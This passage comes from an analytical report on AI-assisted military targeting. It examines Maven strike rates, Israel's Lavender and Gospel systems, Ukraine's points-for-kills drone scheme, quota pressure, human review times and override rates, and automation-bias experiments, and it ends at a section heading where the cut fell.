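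In the war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* describes the first day as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, which did not use Maven. If so, the military could strike far more than 100 targets in a day before Maven, given time to prepare. The tenfold gain makes more sense as a measure of how fast staff can develop new targets. Manson told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

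The pace then fell. According to Rudaw, the total by 4 March was nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets, its sheet for the first 29 days more than 11,000, and its sheet of 6 April more than 13,000. That is roughly 460 a day for the first 13 days, 310 for the next 16 and 220 for the last nine.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day | Source of totals |
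|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | +972 Magazine |
| Gaza, 2023 (first 35 days) | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | +972 Magazine |
| Iran, 2026 (first 38 days) | more than 13,000 | 38 | about 340 | CENTCOM |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021, with the Gospel, than in 2012 without it. The rate tripled in 2023, but strikes in the first days, when the rate was highest, drew on the prewar target bank. Kingsley reports that the air force used up much of that bank within days. The Gospel then refilled it, which, according to the Post's sources, let the campaign continue uninterrupted. In mid-December Israel was still striking up to 250 targets a day. In Gaza, the clearest effect of making targets easier to nominate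 was that the bombing did not have to slow down for lack of them.

### Demands for more targets in Gaza

Quota pressure means orders, rewards or expectations that push staff to produce or approve a certain number of targets. Five Israeli officers told Kingsley that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate" and that there was no time to look closely at each one. A senior officer identified as B. told Abraham that superiors shouted "Bring us more targets", and that when there weren't enough targets on a given day, staff attacked people with lower Lavender scores.

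Another of Abraham's sources described adding about 1,200 names, without orders, to a system that tracked when people came home. The source did this because the number of attacks had fallen. It made sense to the source at the time, but later seemed a serious decision for someone of such low rank. This suggests that an expected pace can work like a quota even if no superior sets a number.

The pressure varied between units. Kingsley reports that several elite units had more time to find small numbers of senior leaders, while most units, especially those in infantry divisions preparing to invade, had very little time to build much longer lists. These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources, some of whom were critical of the campaign. But they come from two separate investigations, and Kingsley and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The pressure therefore probably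 existed in some units, but the accounts don't show how many.

The Israeli military disputes the wider picture of careless targeting. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. It describes its information systems as merely tools for analysts and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The IDF doesn't say in the statement whether commanders asked for a daily number of targets. Both accounts could be true, since a headquarters can require individual examination and also press for more targets than staff can examine properly.

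None of these investigations reproduces a written quota for targets. Kingsley describes the nearest document, an order of 8 October 2023 that allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Military officials called the order a precaution meant to cap the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The high command removed the limit two days later. The order is weak evidence of a quota because it counted civilians at risk rather than targets and, as written, set a maximum.

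### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine openly ties rewards to numbers, whether or not AI nominates the targets. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, units earn points for killing or disabling Russian soldiers and for destroying equipment. They spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online government shop, the Brave1 Market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," the head of the agency behind it told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

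A unit has to prove a hit to earn points. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that every kill needs a video, and that the military ranks the top units each month. At the time, a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25. Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* says that since August 2025 units have earned points for hits confirmed in DELTA, a military information system. The first brigade to order through the new scheme received its drones in six days.

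The scheme now supplies much of the drone force. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of drone units had joined the scheme by April 2026. Units had used points to order more than 33 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment in less than a year, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

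Because the scheme awards points for confirmed hits, padding a list of nominations earns nothing. The point values still affect whom crews attack. A crew that can reach either a tank or a drone pilot gets three times as many points for the pilot. If the ministry wants more pilots killed, human control is working as intended, through point values instead of orders. But a badly set value would mislead hundreds of units at once, and units may neglect tasks that earn no points. The ministry has since extended the points to reconnaissance, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also announced points for snipers and air defence. Successful units can buy more drones and score more hits, so equipment may go to units with easy targets rather than to those that need it most.

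*War Games* (Shuster, 2025) reports that the programme is said to have doubled the drone units' kill count. Some of that rise could come from better records, since units now have a reason to film and submit every hit. A kill count can't show whether crews have become less careful. A video can confirm that a drone hit a soldier, but it may leave out what happened before, such as an attempt to surrender.

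Quota pressure in an AI-assisted headquarters is not by itself evidence that humans are losing influence to machines, because people designed these incentives and people respond to them. But the pressure is more likely to weaken review where target nominations are easy to generate. A Ukrainian crew that wants more points has to find and hit another target, which is hard, while headquarters staff with a long list of machine nominations can raise their numbers by approving more of them.

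### What high output can show

A high daily total may simply reflect a larger war. On 7 October 2023, Israel's high command allowed officers to attack the lowest-ranking fighters, who had never been a priority before. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members, so the order added thousands of possible targets. With enough analysts, staff could have examined each person as carefully as before and still produced a much longer list.

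A backlog of known targets can have the same effect. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets. A backlog would explain why US forces struck about as many targets on the first day as in the next three days combined. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven can produce new target lists within minutes of receiving damage reports, so the later weeks are more informative about it. The dates on the target files would show how much of the total was backlog.

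Output can also rise because the software finds real targets that people missed. The Post describes an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide buried rockets. The Israeli military says its tools have made targeting more accurate. If output rose because the software found more real targets, a reviewer who doesn't know where the files came from should find the new ones at least as well supported as the old ones.

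If standards fell, the content of the target files would show it. The Post reports that at the start of the Gaza war, the military reduced the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what +972 Magazine's sources call "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. A former intelligence official told the magazine that Hamas had some presence in every building, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise a target could. Staff can fill a list from a category that broad without discovering much, whether or not they use AI.

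All these causes probably contributed in Gaza, and neither a daily total nor a low override rate can separate them.

### Signs of quota pressure

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure for quantity and ordinary fatigue. Their timing should differ. Fatigue should get worse over a shift, and automation bias should appear even when nobody is counting. Quota pressure should increase when the total is behind and ease once the staff have reached the expected number. A headquarters that records the time of each nomination and decision could look for several signs:

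- *Approvals bunch before a deadline.* Suppose reviewers normally approve six of every ten nominations, but nine of ten in the hour before the daily report. If a second team, unaware of the time, would still approve only six of those ten, the deadline probably accounts for the other three. The number of approvals alone is not enough, because staff may have good reason to finish files before aircraft take off.
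- *Daily totals cluster at a round number.* If a unit often reports 50 or 51 targets but hardly ever 48 or 49, it is probably working to a target of 50, even if no order mentions one.
- *Thresholds fall when the list runs short.* The headquarters would compare each change in the software's settings with the length of the queue on that day. A change that follows a new accuracy test is less suspicious than one that follows a complaint about an empty list.
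- *Staff add names when strikes slow down.* The 1,200 names in Abraham's account are an example. New intelligence could also explain a sudden addition, so the files should show what the staff had learned since the previous day.
- *Rejected nominations come back.* If a file returns with no new evidence and a different reviewer approves it, the staff may be shopping for a signature.

Quota pressure could also be constant. Investigators would then learn little from timing and would have to compare units that face different demands, such as the elite and infantry units in Kingsley's account.

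These checks need records of rejected nominations as well as approved ones, and armed forces may not keep them. After the 2021 war, a report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that Israel had not collected data on the targets its analysts discarded. Brumfiel, citing the report, writes that this biased the Gospel's training, because the system had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of what analysts had rejected.

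## How long people review each recommendation

Review time is the time a person spends examining one recommendation before approving or rejecting it. If approval is becoming a formality, review time should shrink, and it is easier to measure than judgment. The best-known figure comes from an Israeli intelligence officer, who said that checking a person marked by Lavender in Gaza took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military denies that its analysts worked this way, and some researchers also doubt that they did.

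### Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence counted only a few dozen senior militants as targets the air force could bomb at home. According to Abraham, an officer had to confirm each one's rank, find their address and phone number, and learn when they were at home. Staff could not do this for the tens of thousands of junior fighters the army made targets after 7 October 2023. B., the senior officer who described superiors shouting for more targets, said that Israel had not routinely tracked these junior fighters before the war.

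Lavender supplied the names of potential targets. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Staff set the score above which a person became a potential target, so the length of the list changed whenever they moved that threshold. The list peaked at 37,000 people.

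About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. On a list of 37,000, a 10 per cent error rate means about 3,700 people wrongly marked. With a sample of 300, chance would shift the estimate by only about three percentage points. A bigger problem is that the estimate applies only to the list that staff sampled. When staff lowered the threshold to get more names, they added people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate probably rose. "Affiliated" is also vague. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, and a lenient checker might have counted such workers as correctly marked.

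"Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people on these lists at once. When one of them entered the family home, the system alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that this splits a decision soldiers usually make at once, because a soldier who meets an enemy in uniform sees a lawful target and its location together. With Lavender, staff first had to decide whether a person was a militant and later whether the person in the house was the one on the list, and they could be wrong at either step. If each step were right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, both would be right in only 81 per cent of strikes. Abraham's sources said that bombs sometimes fell when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

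### The 20-second check

B. told Abraham that staff at first checked whether the machine had made an error, but later checked only that the person was a man, which they could tell from the voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant a mistake. B. spent 20 seconds on each person "at this stage", reviewed dozens a day, and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required an examination of the expected harm to civilians.

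The check was weak mainly because it could detect only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a target. Suppose Lavender puts forward 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. A perfect voice check would remove the five women and leave the 95 men. That is a "detection rate" of 5%, using Wolf's term for the rate at which a human operator catches the machine's false targets. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for longer would not have caught these mistakes unless the reviewer also asked whose voice it was.

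The army had apparently decided that junior suspects did not merit more than 20 seconds of review. B. had time for longer checks, since ninety 20-second checks take only half an hour. Another of Abraham's sources defended the short checks, saying that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior commanders. B. also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a serious argument for using the software but not for dropping the check on it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to comparing AI with error-prone humans at all, because people and software produce the outcome together.

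Six intelligence officers spoke to Abraham. Several described checking only that the target was male, but the figure of 20 seconds is one anonymous officer's estimate from memory. That officer, B., could speak reliably about one desk, but not about how long other units spent on each recommendation. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the sources' claims.

The accounts also conflict over dates. One source, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than two weeks at the start of the war. The army approved automatic use of the lists around the end of that period or later, so if E. is right, few strikes can have followed the approval. Another source said that a few weeks into the war the tracking systems came to include everyone Lavender had marked, in which case thousands of strikes may have followed. Either way, the accounts don't show that officers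 approved all 37,000 people in 20 seconds each.

### The military's denial and later reporting

In its April 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF (2024) later published a longer account, last updated in October 2026. It says that being listed in Lavender cannot by itself justify an attack. Under the rules it describes, a trained analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. If staff followed these rules, at least three people considered each case.

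Of the parties to the dispute, only the military could settle it, since it presumably has the target files and records of who handled them. But its account describes what the procedures require and gives no review times. Part of its denial is also hard to accept, because in 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre lectured on a system that rated people by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, according to Abraham. Such a rating is a prediction about who is a militant, even if the software also works as a database. The lecture is not evidence of hasty review, though, and the officer stressed that people made the decisions.

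The rule against relying solely on Lavender could also be met by a very superficial review. A reviewer who checked only that a person with a high score had a male voice would be relying on more than the score, but that check would hardly count as the independent examination that the IDF says its directives require.

The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for its December 2024 investigation. It reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours. The shortest of these reviews is nine times as long as B.'s. But one of the Post's sources said that at certain times staff only had to corroborate that the target was male. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating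 Lavender's predictions at all.

These accounts support B.'s description of the check, though some of the same anonymous people may have spoken to both Abraham and the Post. The Post gives the range of review times but not how common each length was, so the typical review could have taken five minutes or an hour.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) takes the opposite view in a footnote. It says that the first reports, of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike, were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The paper reports an experiment with West Point cadets and leaves the Israeli controversy outside its scope. The footnote cites only the Post's investigation, so it adds no independent evidence of how Israeli staff worked.

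The footnote is right in the narrow sense that the 20 seconds covered one step and a strike needed at least one more. But the Post's reporting does not support the broader claim that nobody approved a target after checking it for a few seconds. The point about confidence levels also fits B.'s account that the army accepted a known error rate and stopped requiring staff to look for the errors.

Elliott reconciles the two sides by distinguishing between gathering data about a person and analysing it. Lavender could be a database, as the military says, and still produce badly vetted targets if too few analysts did further work on each of the 37,000 people. Judging by the reporting, some junior suspects probably got almost no further work in the first weeks, while other targets got hours. Nobody outside the military knows what share of targets fell into each group.

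### The ceiling on review time

Even without records of individual reviews, an outsider can calculate the longest average review that a headquarters could have managed:

average review time ≤ (reviewers × working seconds per reviewer) ÷ nominations

Twenty reviewers who each work 12 hours have 20 × 43,200 = 864,000 seconds between them. If they receive 1,000 nominations, they can spend an average of at most 864 seconds on each, or a little over 14 minutes. With 5,000 nominations, the maximum drops to about 173 seconds. The true average will be lower because people take breaks and attend briefings. If two people have to examine every nomination separately, the maximum for each review is halved.

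The formula can be applied to a US Army goal. Defense News' *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024) reports that the Army wants a team of 20 or fewer, using Maven, to be able to identify and strike 1,000 targets an hour. Breaking Defense quotes Frank Whitworth on a similar vision of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

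| Case | Reviewers | Working time each | Nominations | Ceiling per nomination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 20 | 12 hours | 1,000 | 864 seconds |
| Illustration | 20 | 12 hours | 5,000 | 173 seconds |
| US Army goal (Defense News) | 20 | 1 hour | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| Israeli military lawyers, October 2023 (Elliott's assumptions) | 10 | 100 hours | 3,600 | 1,000 seconds |
| Lavender's list over two weeks, with the staff reported by The Washington Post | 300 | 168 hours | 37,000 | about 4,900 seconds |

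A unit would need 167 reviewers working at once to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 decisions within an hour. A team of 20 could decide well if it had already examined most of the targets, or if most were easy to dismiss, but it could not carefully examine 1,000 unfamiliar files in that time.

Reviewing the 37,000 people on Lavender's list for 20 seconds each takes about 206 working hours, which 20 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in less than a day. At five hours each, the same list takes 185,000 hours, and the Post's 300 soldiers, working 12 hours a day, would need more than seven weeks. Full vetting of everyone was therefore impossible at the pace the army wanted, but reviews could have been much longer than 20 seconds. Over two weeks, 300 people could have given each name about 82 minutes, or about eight minutes if they had spent only a tenth of their time on the list.

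This calculation is crude because the 300 may include people who reviewed nothing and the list kept changing. Even so, a shortage of staff probably did not force reviews down to 20 seconds. A low ceiling on the average review time means that the average review was short, but a high one means only that there was time for longer reviews.

### Why a short review can be sound and a long one idle

If analysts have followed a militant commander for months, the last reviewer may only need to confirm that the person getting into the car is the commander, and twenty seconds could be enough for that. Review time should therefore include earlier human work on the file. Analysts had apparently done little such work on Lavender's junior suspects, since Israel had not routinely tracked them. People had labelled the training data and checked a sample, but nobody may have looked into a particular person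 on the list.

A long review can also be worthless, because the reviewer may leave the file open while waiting for an aircraft or spend the time rereading the machine's own summary. Wolf doubts that an operator under time pressure could retrace how a system combined many features into one score, and thinks it more realistic to ask "Does this look right?" Reviewers can instead check a recommendation against information the machine has not used. The Post describes staff who compared real-time photographs of people in their homes with images of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had corroborated that these people were still active militants, which more time spent on the photographs would not have shown.

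Later checks may not make up for a short first one. The Post's soldier described how one unit estimated the number of civilians near about 50 buildings. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mobile mast and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. If a building appeared to be at most a quarter full, the software showed a green light and the case could go to a commander. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Senior commanders did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they could not pick out the files that needed a closer look.

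An average review time can also hide large differences between types of target. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of 950 junior suspects and two hours on each of 50 senior ones, the average is more than six minutes, even though 95 per cent of the suspects got 20 seconds. A headquarters that reports review times should break them down by type of target.

Showing that review has become shorter requires the same breakdown. Israel used to investigate a few senior militants at length and did not target junior ones at home. The drop from a long investigation to a 20-second check therefore reflects a change in whom the army attacked as well as in how it reviewed them. A fair test would compare senior commanders before and after Lavender, or junior suspects in two periods with different rules. Falling review time would be a clear warning if reviewers also caught fewer mistakes while the type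 of target and the human work done before the review stayed the same.

### What the law requires

The law of war sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but Wolf considers the rule likely to be part of customary law too, in which case it would bind both countries.

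"Feasible" means practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a state must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which may be a delay, a need for more staff or the escape of real targets. Suppose a longer review would halve the number of mistakes. If 200 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, it prevents 100 mistaken attacks, but if ten are wrong, it prevents only five. The longer review could therefore be required in the first case and optional in the second. A fixed minimum review time would be too short for a doubtful name on a list and too long for a tank that is firing at troops. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, likewise reject a single threshold of certainty for attacking, which they think does not reflect how targeting works.

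Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage, from choosing the features that raise a person's score to locating the person for the strike, and not only at final approval. The army's sample of several hundred names was a precaution, but it doesn't excuse carelessness at other stages. In 1999, NATO hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for a different one, an error that legal work on the intended target could not have prevented.

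A committee that reviewed the 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, called the duty to verify "high but not absolute". It gave commanders some discretion over how to use their resources and said that a few failures do not make precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of cases. Lavender's 90 per cent accuracy would be a weak defence under this standard, although the committee gave no figure. One wrong person in ten is a lot to excuse as a few failures, especially if, as Abraham's sources said, the army knew that its remaining check would not catch these errors.

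Israel's High Court was stricter in *HCJ 769/02*, its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity, placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and demanded careful verification in cases of doubt. The judgment concerned civilians who take a direct part in fighting. The army treats Hamas fighters as members of an armed group who may be attacked because of their membership, so it could argue that the judgment does not cover them. But when Lavender produces a name, the doubt is whether that person is a member at all. Human Rights Watch warns against replacing the legal assessment of this question with a probability.

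A 20-second review is therefore not unlawful in itself, but it is hard to defend if reviewers had time to spare and a few more minutes would have caught many of the men flagged by mistake. The reported staffing suggests they had time. Whether more time would have helped depends on what they could look up, such as who was using the phone that week.

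## How often people overrule the machine

A low override rate can come from rubber-stamping or from very good software. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists rejection and correction rates among the things to verify about human oversight, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean the oversight is good.

How often reviewers overrule the system depends on its accuracy *a*, the share *c* of wrong recommendations they reject, and the share *f* of correct recommendations they reject.

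override rate = (1 − a)c + af

The first term counts the errors that reviewers catch, and the second counts the good recommendations they reject. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and *f* is zero, so reviewers reject no good ones. At the first, the system is 90 per cent accurate, and reviewers catch ten of its 100 errors. At the second, the system is 99 per cent accurate, and reviewers catch all ten of its errors. Both headquarters report an override rate of 1 per cent, but the first has approved 90 wrong targets and the second none.

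A higher override rate is no easier to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects every tenth file without reading it will overrule the software 10 per cent of the time, however good it is.

| Reviewers | a | c | f | Override rate | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 | Correct targets rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a tenth of errors | 90% | 10% | 0 | 1% | 90 | 0 |
| Catch every error | 99% | 100% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
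| Reject one in ten at random | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Catch every error | 90% | 100% | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

If Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, as reported, and a voice check caught one in 20 of its errors, operators would overrule 0.5 per cent of its recommendations. A commander who saw only that figure might conclude that the list was 99.5 per cent accurate.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts the risks that people introduce by intervening as well as those from the AI. In targeting, a commander could reasonably accept a higher *f* to get a higher *c*, because wrongly rejecting a nomination may let a fighter escape, but wrongly approving one may kill a family.

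### Planting known mistakes

A seeded-error test places known mistakes among the recommendations to see how many the reviewers catch. Suppose an inspector adds 40 wrong nominations to the queue at each of the two headquarters with a 1 per cent override rate. The careless reviewers should catch about four and the careful ones all 40. If the inspector also adds nominations known to be correct, the test can measure *f* too.

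Once *c* and *f* are known, the ordinary override rate *r* becomes useful, because the formula can be turned round to estimate the system's accuracy:

a = (c − r) ÷ (c − f)

This gives (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ 0.10, or 90 per cent, for the careless reviewers and 99 per cent for the careful ones. The calculation fails if *c* equals *f*, because reviewers who reject right and wrong files equally often will have the same overall rejection rate however accurate the software is. It also needs plenty of planted errors. Four catches out of 40 are compatible with a true catch rate of about 3 to 24 per cent, which would put the system's accuracy between roughly 67 and 96 per cent.

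*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The radiologists could see the image the whole time, so access to independent evidence was not enough to protect them from the wrong suggestions.

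*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers at a child-welfare hotline, who saw a risk score for each report and decided whether to pass it on for investigation. Some scores were wrong because of a software fault. When the software wrongly marked reports as ones that had to go forward, the workers overruled it in 43 per cent of cases. They used other information about the case, and were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. Their decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed ones.

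These results, from two very different jobs, show that experienced people can miss most of a machine's errors in one setting and catch a large share in another. They don't give a catch rate that anyone could apply to a targeting cell.

The result also depends on which errors the testers plant. The Lieber Institute describes software that classifies a disabled civilian's gait as a sign of a threat, and warns that reviewers are likely to miss such mistakes when the mistakes match their own assumptions. A test that planted only lorries labelled as tanks would overstate how well reviewers catch errors about people.

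Planted errors can also serve as training. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites research in which users who had encountered system errors during training checked more carefully afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on known-wrong cases, and says that overriding the system should not harm their careers where managers measure throughput. Analysts whose superiors are shouting for more targets don't have that protection.

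### The aircraft experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the best-known experiment on automation bias in a military task, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries using pictures of aircraft. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

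Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier and five harder trials, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. In a control condition, participants got no advice.

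Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier trials, because the harder ones sometimes hid a feature that participants needed to check the advice.

| Easier trials with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
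| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when given it | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row come from a statistical model and are about twice as high as the raw percentages because the two calculations divide by different totals. The cadets' 516 trials appear to be all the easier ones in which they received AI advice, including those where the advice was right and they had no wrong advice to follow. If half the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 trials (7.8 per cent) and the public did so in 143 of 796 (18.0 per cent). The model uses only the wrong-advice trials and also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, so its estimates are a better measure of how often people followed bad advice.

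Even these figures probably understate the problem, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no correct answer to switch from. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. If their first answers in the easier trials were equally accurate, wrong advice led about one in ten cadets and about one in three members of the public to abandon a correct answer.

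The rows on correct advice need more caution. The paper counts every failure to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Cadets did not switch in 229 of about 258 correct-advice trials, or 89 per cent. They are unlikely to have refused nearly all the good advice they got, and most had probably given the right answer already. On the same assumption about first answers, only about 30 of the cadets' 229 cases were real refusals, against about 300 of the public's 718. The cadets may therefore have rejected correct advice much less often than the public, even though the two groups' percentages are nearly identical.

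Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer, so their conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias is weakly supported. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped, but they did not test the training itself, and in their model neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice.

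The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised accuracy separately from credentials, so the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. If officers base their trust on credentials, that trust will be well calibrated only to the extent that the test reports they receive are accurate.

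### How far the result carries into a headquarters

Cadets are future officers, and fewer than half of the 529 invited took part. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a tail shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair point about the task, but less so about trust in the adviser.

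The experiment could detect people acting on wrong advice but not people failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error with clinical software. Correct warnings greatly reduced mistakes, but participants also acted on incorrect warnings and overlooked prescribing errors that the software had not flagged. An override rate leaves out unflagged errors because there is no recommendation to override. In targeting, these would include failing to notice a clinic that the software never marked as protected.

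Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using the Maven Smart System normally sees the picture with the box already drawn on it. Answering first may make people stubborn, but it ensures that they have looked. No commander in the experiment was waiting for more identifications, either. The experiment therefore measures what people tend to do without outside pressure. It helps rule out the idea that every trained person defers to a machine by reflex, but it provides little evidence about how people behave on a shift with a daily target.

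An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a military decision-support system in two experiments. Its abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports 2,015 participants from the Israeli military and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was greatest when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

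This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence about whether they catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose participants approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by officers and 60 of 100 proposed by software. They trust the software less, but the 60 strikes they approve could still include most of its errors. Testing whether they catch mistakes would require planting errors in the software's recommendations and comparing how often participants approve the right and wrong ones. Explanations are an improvement only if they raise approval of correct recommendations more than of wrong ones.

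The result is also hard to reconcile with the accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants in an experiment know they are being watched, and nobody dies if they hesitate. B., the officer who described those checks, worked under an army policy that allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists. Someone can distrust a system and still approve its output because superiors have decided it is good enough. Kahn and colleagues similarly trace such cases to decisions by senior commanders rather than to an operator's bias.

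Higher-ranking officers have answered questions about trust, though not under test conditions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read descriptions of a fictional war in which features of an AI system, such as its precision and autonomy, varied at random, and rated how much they trusted it. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.59 for moderate precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control or international rules applied.

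Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The officers' stated views were discerning, but a survey can't show whether someone who prefers human control will exercise it when tired. The link between precision and trust could also become a problem.

### When good software makes reviewers worse

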